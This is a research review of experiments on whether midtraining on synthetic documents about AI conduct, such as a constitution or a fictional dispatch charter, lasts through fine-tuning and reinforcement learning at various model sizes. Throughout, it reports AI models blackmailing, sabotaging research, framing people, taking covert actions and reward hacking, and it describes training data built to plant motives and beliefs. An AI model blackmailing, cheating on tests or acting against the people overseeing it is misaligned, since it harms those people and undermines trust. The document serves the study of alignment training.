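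They concluded that it came from pretraining and that post-training had not removed it. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers believe that in a situation unlike those conversations, a model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves like the AI characters in its pretraining text. Two results support this. When they ran a reduced version of Anthropic's safety post-training on a model from Haiku, its smallest class, the rate of such behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. And in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

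If this account is right, ordinary safety training hid a disposition from pretraining without removing it, and the disposition still appeared in situations the training examples didn't cover. Two models with different pretraining could then behave alike in every conversation that resembled their post-training and differently in others.

The researchers tried to change the disposition itself by training base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. To produce the documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided each into subtypes. It then wrote several documents for each subtype, revised them and discarded those that fitted the constitution poorly. The researchers asked for a range of tones, including some criticism of the constitution. They also added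 fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator describes its reasons. Neither the documents nor the stories dealt specifically with blackmail.

After training on the documents, the models had a small amount of instruction tuning on general conversations. A varied set of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large set with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount the researchers tried. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations cut the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

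The researchers found that learning to recite a constitution went together with learning to follow it. Models that recalled more of its contents also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. However, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. This was still true of Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

### Keeping a lead through reinforcement learning

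The blackmail rates above are for models before reinforcement learning. To test whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model and trained all of them on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. They chose the tasks that seemed most likely to reduce blackmail.

The baseline had only instruction tuning on general data, mostly mathematics and coding. A second version had the constitution documents followed by the same instruction tuning. Two more had the documents and then better examples, of harmless conduct in one version and of thoughtful answers about the model's own values in the other. Only comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also changed the examples.

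During reinforcement learning, the researchers tested the models in three ways: with the blackmail scenario and others like it, with questions about the constitution, and with an automated assessment of behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the baseline improved, but the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead on all three kinds of test. They misbehaved less and showed more conduct that the company considers admirable.

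Keeping a lead is a weaker result than keeping the whole gap. If reinforcement learning had lowered the baseline rate from 65% to 40% and the other rate from 19% to 15% (the final rates are invented), the order would be the same, but the gap would have shrunk from 46 points to 25, or 54% of its original size. Anthropic's results rule out full convergence during this training but don't establish how much of the gap remained.

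Kutasov and colleagues make the stronger claim that the documents interact positively with reinforcement learning and lead to a better final model. But the final model could be better because two separate improvements add up. A positive interaction in the strict sense would mean that reinforcement learning improved the model with documents more than it improved the baseline, widening the gap between them. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values, a result they cannot explain.

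Still, this experiment addresses a weakness in the work of Tice and colleagues, whose safety training targeted other harms. The later training in Anthropic's test rewarded harmless behaviour directly. That should have given the baseline a good chance to catch up, but it didn't, at least over the length of this run.

Post-training alone can nevertheless bring the blackmail rate close to zero. The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on three scenarios of this kind. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turns down a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of a different kind of example, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, lowered the rate as much.

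At such low rates, the blackmail scenario can no longer show whether pretraining matters. Anthropic reports no blackmail in this test from its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, so two current models with very different pretraining could get the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many ways besides the documents, but the comparison shows that models can both score low on one scenario and still differ on other tests.

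Kutasov and colleagues write that they have no systematic evidence about scale. Most of their experiments used models of the Haiku class or the larger Sonnet class, and they did not compare retention between the two. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers write that they cannot rule out that the methods will weaken as models become more capable.

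### Why the results might differ

The two experiments have less in common than a shared interest in midtraining suggests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The size of o4-mini | Haiku class |
| Documents | Scenarios in which an AI acts well or badly | Texts about Claude's constitution, and stories |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | Up to about 350 million tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Tasks that reward harmless behaviour |
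| Tests close to the documents | Questions about the same scenarios | Questions about the constitution |
| Tests far from the documents | Covert actions, impossible coding problems | Blackmail, sabotage, framing someone for a crime |
| Version with misaligned documents | Yes | No |

The amount of text was about the same, so it is an unlikely explanation. The text's share of training might still have differed, since neither company has disclosed how long it pretrained these models. Lu and colleagues found that the share mattered more than the absolute amount.

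How similar the documents were to the tests explains the results within OpenAI's experiment well, where the effect was clear on the article questions, smaller on the textbook questions and absent on average in work with tools. It does not explain why the two companies' results differed, because Anthropic's documents were also very different from its blackmail test, yet the models trained on them did much better on it.

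The two groups' results roughly agree on the one scenario they both used. OpenAI's blackmail test is a slightly adapted version of Anthropic's, and in both tests the model with aligned documents did better than the baseline after reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent conflict between the experiments therefore comes from the other tests. Anthropic did not report results on impossible coding problems, and Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

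The content of the documents could matter. OpenAI used general stories about AI systems, while many of Anthropic's documents were about Claude, the character the model would later be trained to play. A disposition attached to that character might carry over to more situations. The results with different names fit this idea, but stories about AI in general also reduced blackmail, which counts against it. Anthropic considers it essential to explain the reasons for good conduct, but this cannot be the whole difference, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative.

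Anthropic's baseline was also trained without any of the documents, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of good examples from the effect of training on a lot of text about AI conduct of any kind. OpenAI's design could separate them, and in its chat tests the second effect was about as large as the whole benefit. A version trained on an equal amount of text about badly behaved AI would have shown whether the same was true at Anthropic.

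The most obvious possible explanation is the kind of reinforcement learning. Training that rewards harmless behaviour can strengthen good tendencies a model already has, while training on mathematics and code mostly neither rewards nor penalises them. Anthropic's experiments with *Model Spec Midtraining* give this some support, although they used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning. The midtraining documents lowered average rates of harmful action at every amount of fine-tuning on good conduct, but only slightly when large fine-tuning sets included written reasoning.

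Neither company varied the documents and the reinforcement learning separately, so the data cannot show which mattered more. A crossed experiment would need six runs at one model size, with two sets of documents and a baseline each followed by both kinds of reinforcement learning. Testing for an effect of scale would require repeating those runs at a second size, at minimum. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes the evidence on lasting effects as mixed and focuses on how midtraining and post-training interact.

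### How reinforcement learning selects among habits

Experiments on mathematics show more clearly how reinforcement learning can affect habits from pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and on up to three collections of solved problems. A program can recognise each collection by its style. TinyGSM gives solutions as short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose.

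After pretraining, the models answered in a mixture of styles. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on the GSM8K school math problems, without instruction tuning first. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever its style. The models soon used a single style almost always. In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections, this shift happened during the first pass through the problems, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy.

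Three of the mixtures allow a comparison between sizes.

| Solved problems in pretraining | Style after reinforcement learning, 150 million | Style after reinforcement learning, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | TinyGSM code | Prose |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Prose |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

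The smaller models ended up alike despite their different pretraining, but the larger ones did not. This contradicts the idea that larger models always converge more completely. The pattern probably depends on ability. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model can work out more answers in prose, while the smaller one relies on simple, predictable code. A larger model also couldn't settle on the prose style of OpenMathInstruct2 without having seen that collection in pretraining.

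A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning poorly predicted which answer style it would use afterwards. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections ended up answering in prose, although it had used prose least often at the start and had been more accurate with TinyGSM code. A smaller model, pretrained on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in that style and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM.

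The researchers then doubled OpenMathInstruct1 from four passes to eight. The new base model used the styles in similar proportions to the earlier one and was also more accurate with TinyGSM code. But reinforcement learning now made it favor OpenMathInstruct1, and its final accuracy was lower. Pretraining had created a difference between the two models that hardly showed in their proportions of styles, and reinforcement learning made it nearly complete. In terms of retention, the gap grew many times over.

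How much of the original mixture survives also depends on a setting that developers choose. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's predictions have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. With β at 0.001, the smaller model with all three collections gave up every style but TinyGSM. With β at 0.01, it kept some answers in prose and reached about the same accuracy. Removing the penalty had much the same result as the lower setting.

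The algorithm also mattered. These results come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. With a related method called GRPO, models settled on one style even with the higher penalty, and their accuracy often collapsed briefly in the process. The researchers also tried expert iteration, in which a model writes 64 answers to each problem and the base model then trains on the correct ones. This shifted the styles only slightly, perhaps because every round restarted from the base model, and it improved accuracy less. Two studies of safety pretraining could therefore find very different retention at the same model size because they used different algorithms or penalties.

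These findings suggest an explanation for the two company experiments. Documents about good conduct may make such conduct more common in a model's early answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards harmlessness would then strengthen it, as in Anthropic's test, while rewards for correct mathematics would not consistently favour it. Neither company tested this explanation, and the choice between TinyGSM and prose differs from a safety disposition. The style of a solution affects whether a model gets the answer right, so the reward acts on it at every step, whereas most mathematics problems offer no opportunity to deceive or blackmail anyone.

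## Midtrained motives from 4 billion to 110 billion parameters

Post-training often rewards behavior that fits more than one motive. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a motive to models with 4 billion to 110 billion parameters during midtraining, then fine-tuned them on a related task. When every fine-tuning example fit both the midtrained motive and an alternative, larger models followed the midtrained motive more often than smaller ones. When 2% of the examples contradicted the midtrained motive, models of every size mostly stopped following it.

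### Two rules for choosing a crew

The Dispatch task takes place in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk can follow a charter loosely based on sharing work fairly. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. If crews are tied, the clerk compares the time since their last voyage, then their deferrals that quarter, then their registry rank. A clerk can instead pick the crew with the lowest total price, which is not a factor in the charter.

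In one training example, a voyage with a difficulty of 4 needs three sailors for five days. Only one crew, Kest, has enough skill, at 5, so a clerk following the charter would choose it. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next crew, so a clerk minimising cost would choose it too. If Kest charged more than 510 coins, only the clerk following the charter would still choose it, so changing the prices is enough to separate the two rules.

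The researchers midtrained three versions of each model. One trained on synthetic documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on synthetic documents about clerks who minimise cost, and the third, the control, only on ordinary midtraining text. Each set of synthetic documents was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The synthetic documents included manuals, incident reports and newspaper articles, and about half worked through a specific assignment. The researchers then instruction-tuned all three versions on about 100 million tokens and finally fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments.

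The researchers recorded 3,000 decisions from each model, all on voyages where the two rules lead to different crews. On average, the crew chosen under the charter cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

### When every example fits both rules

The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples alone. For each model size, the results are from the largest amount of text on which the researchers trained all three versions.

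| Model | Tokens of documents | Charter documents | Control | Cost documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 5% |

The documents had almost no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model in any amount. At 12 billion parameters, charter documents raised the rate from 22% to 65%. The largest model reached 90%, and increasing its charter documents to a billion tokens gave no further improvement (89%).

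Each larger model followed the charter more often, but the effect of the documents did not increase consistently with size. The gap between the charter version and the control was 43 points at 12 billion parameters, 32 at 27 billion and 53 at 110 billion. The two largest models also received almost four times as much text about the charter. At similar doses, the gap varies less regularly with size.

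| Tokens of documents | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 point | 10 points | 8 points | – |
| 19 to 20 million | – | 31 points | 14 points | 31 points |
| 50 million | 3 points | 43 points | 36 points | – |
| 190 million | – | – | 32 points | 53 points |

Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the effect appeared somewhere between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap than the 12-billion-parameter one at every dose tested on both models. GLM-4.5-Air had a larger gap than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma at both doses tested on the two, but it comes from a different developer, and its run with 20 million tokens used an earlier training recipe.

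The control models suggest how much of this could be chance. They never saw a document about the charter, so the amount of ordinary text in their midtraining should hardly affect how often they follow it. But the four controls at 27 billion parameters, each from a single training run, followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, with no clear trend. Given that variation, a 7-point difference between two gaps means little.

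The smallest model may have learned more than its behaviour showed. When 2% of its fine-tuning examples favoured the charter over cost, the version trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for its control. This looks like a masked difference, though the result again comes from one run. The model was capable of the task, since it followed the charter about 95% of the time after fine-tuning in which every example favoured the charter.

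In the larger models, fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples increased the effect of the documents. Among decisions that matched one rule or the other, the charter and cost versions of the 110-billion-parameter model differed by 31 points before fine-tuning and 88 points after. The difference grew from 30 to 56 points at 12 billion parameters and from 35 to 66 at 27 billion. Retention was therefore about 190% in both Gemma models and 280% in the largest model. The figures from before fine-tuning are rough, because the models often gave unreadable answers or chose crews that neither rule would select.

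Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they compared five model sizes: larger models lost more of a planted preference during tuning that also didn't mention it. But their tuning data never involved the companies in question. In Dispatch, every fine-tuning example showed exactly what a clerk following the charter would have done. A model that already knew the charter could fit the examples by using it, and training would then strengthen that habit.

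### Two contrary examples in a hundred

The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with assignments in which the cheapest crew won even though the charter favoured a different one. The other examples still fitted both rules.

| Model and charter documents | Charter followed, ambiguous examples only | Charter followed, 2% contrary | Control, 2% contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion, 50 million tokens | 65% | 9% | 8% |
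| 27 billion, 190 million tokens | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| 110 billion, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 5% |
| 110 billion, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | – |

The contrary examples overrode the documents at every model size where the documents had worked. Even after training on a billion tokens of charter documents, the largest model chose the cheapest crew 78% of the time.

The content of these examples makes it less surprising that so few could do this. The other 98% of the fine-tuning data has no bearing on which rule is right, so the 164 contrary examples are the only evidence on that question, and they all favour the same rule. So few examples also had a large effect on the control models, which had no midtraining on the rules. Using 164 examples that favoured the charter instead raised the control from 43% to 85% at 27 billion parameters, and from 37% to 77% at 110 billion.

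Most of the effect of midtraining also disappeared when Baines and colleagues trained the largest model on a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured cost and the rest were ambiguous. Contrary examples can therefore weaken the effect even when an equal number of examples support the midtrained motive.

The one partial exception was the 110-billion-parameter model with 190 million tokens of cost documents. After fine-tuning with 2% of examples favouring the charter, it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for its control. The paper describes the preference as reversed in both directions, but this model chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's, which it picked 38% of the time. The preference did not persist in this way when the same model had only 20 million tokens of cost documents.

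The largest model's result also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Contrary examples reduced the gap between its charter version and the control from 53 points to 8, so 15% of the gap remained. In log-odds, 38% remained, because the rates had fallen close to zero. At 12 billion parameters, 2% of the gap remained in percentage points and 7% in log-odds, and at 27 billion the charter version ended up below its control. The largest model may therefore have kept a little more of the effect of its midtraining, although it mostly chose the cheapest crew.

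After ambiguous fine-tuning, raising the price of the charter's choice barely changed how often the largest model followed the charter. After fine-tuning with 2% contrary examples, the model followed the charter less often overall, and the rate kept falling as the price rose.

### Models that recite a charter they do not follow

The contrary examples changed the largest model's behavior but hardly changed its answers to questions. Baines and colleagues compared a version trained only on ambiguous examples with one whose examples were 2% contrary. They gave both versions a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the seven provisions that can decide a choice of crew. They also asked both versions to explain how they would choose a crew and to answer everyday questions, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses.

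The two versions had about the same knowledge of the charter and listed its criteria equally readily. They applied its particular rules to unrelated questions at similar rates and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often. But on actual assignments, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

A company that tested its models only in conversation would have missed the override. The result also complicates the idea of erasure, because the model still knew the charter after training on the contrary examples, which only stopped that knowledge from influencing its choice. In tests on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, reminding the model of the charter by telling it to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter by name did not significantly change its choices, but listing all the charter's rules in the prompt did.

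### Rules missing from the examples

Developers cannot demonstrate good behaviour for every situation in post-training, so they hope that midtraining on documents about a set of principles will fill the gaps. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning on examples that all favoured the charter, but in which only five of its seven provisions decided the outcome. The other two, the weekly limit on voyages and the comparison of deferrals, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

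Midtraining made little difference on the five demonstrated provisions. Controls followed the charter at least 95% of the time at every size. Models trained on charter documents did so at least 94% of the time, as did most of the models trained on documents about minimising cost. Post-training that teaches a behaviour directly and thoroughly can make models with different earlier training behave alike at 4 billion parameters as well as at 110 billion.

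A difference remained on the two provisions missing from the fine-tuning examples. Charter documents raised the rate of following these provisions from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% at 27 billion parameters, with no major gain at 12 billion. Fine-tuning had erased the effect of midtraining only for the behaviour it covered, so testing only the demonstrated provisions would have wrongly suggested that the whole effect was gone.

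Part of this effect came from worked examples in the documents. Showing a clerk applying a principle had a much stronger effect than describing the principle. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two missing provisions with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. In a separate test with ambiguous fine-tuning, they removed the examples of every provision from the 12-billion-parameter model's documents. Its rate of following the charter fell from 65% to 37%; the control's rate was 22%.

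The researchers found a less encouraging pattern with an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and lists are numbered from one. They midtrained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on coding solutions that used four of its rules but never used another four, such as writing logical operators in capitals. The published figures show how often models used the omitted rules both before and after fine-tuning, which the main Dispatch results do not.

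Models without the documents used the missing rules about 1% of the time or less, so each rate below is almost the whole gap.

| Model | Equal documents, before | After | Retention | Documents in proportion to size, before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 39% | 8% | 22% | 48% | 9% | 20% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 49% | 26% | 53% | 60% | 24% | 41% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 41% | 11% | 26% | 75% | 50% | 67% |

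When every model received 40 million tokens of documents, retention showed no trend with size and was highest in the middle model. When the researchers increased the documents in proportion to parameter count, from 22 million tokens to 200 million, retention rose with size. Larger models thus retained more only when they had also received more text about the rules. Results for individual rules were erratic. In the 31-billion-parameter model with equal documents, the use of capitalised operators rose from 23% to 56%, while the use of a special symbol for multiplying lists fell from 84% to zero.

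These results were measured after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, and the amount of fine-tuning also mattered. After 256 examples, the 12-billion-parameter model in the equal-documents condition had lost nothing, and the largest model had kept about 70%. If the study had stopped there, it would have found that the smallest model retained the most.

Silent fine-tuning had opposite effects in the two tasks. The ambiguous Dispatch examples repeatedly trained models to choose the crew the charter called for, while the Python solutions trained them to write Python without the missing rules. Examples that never mention a behaviour may still make it less common by training the model to do something else in the same setting.

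### Reinforcement learning on the same task

All the Dispatch results so far come from supervised fine-tuning. To try reinforcement learning, the researchers used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and, like Nutter and colleagues, grafted the effect of the documents onto Google's finished assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples produced a smaller effect in this model than in the others. The model followed the charter 40% of the time with charter documents and 20% without them. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments instead, in which the model could not reason first, the difference was only 8 points, and both versions favoured the cheapest crew.

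Letting the model reason before answering gave the version with charter documents a moderate advantage even before reinforcement learning, and 256 training steps reduced that advantage slightly. In its written reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, but it chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

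The result may be weak because the grafted model favoured low prices from the start. Before any training on the task, it chose the cheapest crew 32% of the time and the charter's crew 26%, despite the charter documents. On ambiguous assignments, following either rule earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened whichever was already more common. Zhao and colleagues saw reinforcement learning favour one style of mathematical solution among several, but it was not always the style that had been most common.

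The comparison is also flawed because the charter version received 190 million tokens of midtraining documents, while its control received 50 million. That difference would more likely exaggerate the effect of midtraining than hide it.

Reinforcement learning did not reduce the use of midtrained rules in every test. When a grafted 31-billion-parameter model learned Python 4, reinforcement learning increased its use of the missing rules, but this levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. Results from the two company experiments were also mixed. Documents about well-behaved AI made no consistent difference in OpenAI's chat and tool tests after training for ability, while Anthropic's models kept their lead through training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

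### When most of the examples agree with the documents

Contrary examples may have less effect when the rest of post-training supports the midtrained principles. Baines and colleagues repeated the email-agent experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which the fine-tuning examples follow the principles in the documents. They tested two of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and used the released data and trained models where they could.

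They first checked the released models, and found rates of harmful action close to the published ones.

| Model | Before either intervention | Fine-tuning alone | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The same documents made a difference of 45 points in one model and 3 points in another of the same size. Fine-tuning alone had removed most of the harmful behaviour in Qwen3, which left less for midtraining to improve. Because the effect of midtraining can vary this much between models of equal size, a comparison of one small and one large model is weak evidence about the effect of size.

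The researchers then replaced some of the good answers with answers that went against the principles. In their own Qwen2.5 models, replacing 2% raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. The gap shrank only from 38 points to 34, so 89% of it remained, or 57% in log-odds. By this measure, far more of midtraining's effect remained than in Dispatch.

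Contrary answers made up 2% of the data in both experiments. In Dispatch, the other examples weren't relevant to the question, but here they demonstrated the principles, so contrary answers were a small minority of the relevant examples. That probably explains much of the difference in results, although the documents, models and tests differed too.

Larger shares of answers opposing the principles did more damage. At 20%, the midtrained Qwen2.5 model acted harmfully 67% of the time, as often as before either intervention. Qwen3 changed more gradually and returned to its original rate only at 80%. The midtrained versions still did better than the others at every share tested.

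*Model Spec Midtraining* had reported greater resistance to contrary answers. In that test, however, the midtrained Qwen2.5 model already acted harmfully about 50% of the time with no contrary answers, compared with 5% in the paper's main result. This was so close to the model's original rate that it had little room to get worse. When Baines and colleagues started from a rate near 5%, harmful behavior rose much more steeply.

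They also repeated a simpler experiment from the same work. One model trains on documents that attribute a preference for certain cheeses to loyalty to America, and another trains on documents that attribute it to a concern for affordability. Both are then fine-tuned on examples of a model preferring those cheeses, with neither value mentioned. If the explanation matters, the same fine-tuning should make the first model more favourable to America and the second more concerned about affordability.

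To isolate this effect, the researchers calculated

*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

where *T* measures how strongly a model shows the broader value. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese examples, beyond any effect they had by themselves. Across six open models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not statistically significant. Mistral's Nemo model showed the strongest effect for affordability and none for America. The Llama model showed the strongest effect for America and none for affordability.

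### Documents that oppose what a model already believes

Because Dispatch is invented, models have few existing associations with its charter. Training on real safety documents often has to change associations a model has already learned, which may be harder.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant. They trained it on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, as useful because it helps developers find faulty tests. They then rewarded it for cheating on programming problems. Models that learn to cheat this way often begin to misbehave in unrelated situations too, and the researchers hoped the documents would prevent this.

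The assistant accepted the documents' view in conversation and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for those models. Stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

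In another test, documents linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model did not already associate with it. After learning to cheat, models expressed those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer later training by adding a new association but do not easily replace an old one. If so, Dispatch may overstate how well midtraining would work on traits such as honesty or a wish to avoid shutdown, which web text already connects with AI in many ways.

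Other work also suggests that the effects of earlier training are weaker when something conflicts with it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that reinforcement learning largely overrode a 20-billion-parameter model's earlier training when it rewarded the model for breaking rules from that training, though some effects survived. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on documents about a constitution helped in several settings. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or a conflict after instruction tuning.

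### How far the size comparison can be trusted

The Dispatch experiment covers the widest range of sizes in this line of work, with the largest model having about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its comparison of the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, with the others is shaky because GLM-4.5-Air uses only about 12 billion of its 110 billion parameters for each token, whereas the Gemma 3 models use all of theirs. In computation per token, it is closer to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than to a conventional model with 110 billion.

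The final fine-tuning also differed between the two families. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The added parameters were throughout each layer in the Gemma models, but only in the attention components in GLM-4.5-Air. This more restricted fine-tuning might leave more of the midtraining in place, and so make GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, look more resistant than it otherwise would.

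Most results come from a single training run each. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning five times for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, but only with a small amount of midtraining. Their instruction tuning was light, using about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training. They did no preference tuning, and they used reinforcement learning only in the grafted models. Full post-training might weaken the midtrained motive before training on the task-specific examples began. It might also include more examples that happened to support or oppose that motive.

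An experiment with a larger model provides no evidence that greater size solves the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* midtrained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, on documents teaching that unsafe behaviour belonged to a special mode marked by an invented token. It then fine-tuned the models to give dangerous advice in that mode and checked how they behaved outside it. The method worked on the smaller model but had mixed results on the larger one.

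At 120 billion parameters, midtraining on several kinds of unsafe behaviour reduced dangerous advice outside the mode from 49% to 21%, and wider misbehaviour from 41% to 17%. At 550 billion, it significantly reduced wider misbehaviour but had little effect on dangerous advice. In a separate series at 120 billion parameters, results improved as the documents increased to 300 million tokens, but with 1.8 billion tokens the rate of dangerous advice rose from 26% to 38%. The researchers suggest that with so many descriptions of misbehaviour, a model may learn the behaviour more readily than the condition for it.

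## Evidence that larger models hold on to their pretraining

Larger models tend to lose less of their pretrained knowledge when developers train them further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that larger models return faster to their earlier behaviour when new training works against their safety training. Both findings seem to count against the idea that post-training erases more in larger models. However, a model can keep its knowledge while changing its behaviour, and a fast return under further training is weak evidence of how two finished assistants differ before that training.

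### Training as compression

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity, the pull back towards pretraining, by treating a language model as a compression program. If a model predicts a text well, a program can use the predictions to store the text in few bits, with short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The length of the code is

code length = sum over all tokens of −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

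Pretraining and instruction tuning both reduce this quantity, so a model trained on several datasets in effect compresses all of them at once.

The argument represents each dataset as a branching tree. Each branch adds a token, which for simplicity is always 0 or 1, and each node has a weight equal to the probability of the text leading to it. Ji and colleagues assume that a model learns the top layers of this tree perfectly and nothing below them, and that a model with more parameters learns more layers. For several datasets together, the weight of a node is

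combined weight = Σ (size of dataset × weight in that dataset) ÷ total size

Pretraining text dominates the combined tree because there is so much more of it.

They then add a small third dataset, which stands for further fine-tuning. If the pretraining text is *k* times as large as the post-training data, their main theorem says that

change in fit to post-training data ≈ constant × *k* × change in fit to pretraining text

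where "fit" means how well the model compresses a dataset. With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.4 billion of instruction tuning, *k* is about 4,400. Unless the constant is very small, a little further training would then disturb the fit to the post-training data far more than the fit to the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one, and the small dataset is the weak spring:

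force ∝ size of dataset × change in KL divergence between model and dataset

The theorem assumes that a model trains on all three datasets together, but real models train on them one after another, and the latest data can have an outsized effect. Tice and colleagues' documents changed the base model most when they came last, although there were far fewer of them. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

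The definitions also conflict. The theorem uses a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the paper treats a higher value as worse. The theorem is therefore weaker support for the claim that the smaller dataset's fit deteriorates than for the claim that it changes more.

The theorem also gives no direct reason to expect an effect of model size, so the case for one rests on the experiments. A larger model learns more layers of the tree, but the number of layers drops out of the final result, which depends on the relative sizes of the datasets. Larger models would be more elastic only if their developers also gave them more pretraining text relative to post-training data.

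### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance (a pretrained model tends to stay as it is) and rebound (a post-trained model returns quickly towards its pretrained state).

To test resistance, they split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a version of the model after training on each one. They collected each version's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and vice versa. If models resist change, returning to an earlier state should be easier, so later versions trained on earlier answers should have a lower training loss.

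Going back to an earlier version gave a lower loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on general instructions, going from the third version back to the first gave a loss of 0.167, while going forward gave 0.235. On conversations about safety, the same model's losses were almost equal, at 0.285 going back and 0.288 going forward.

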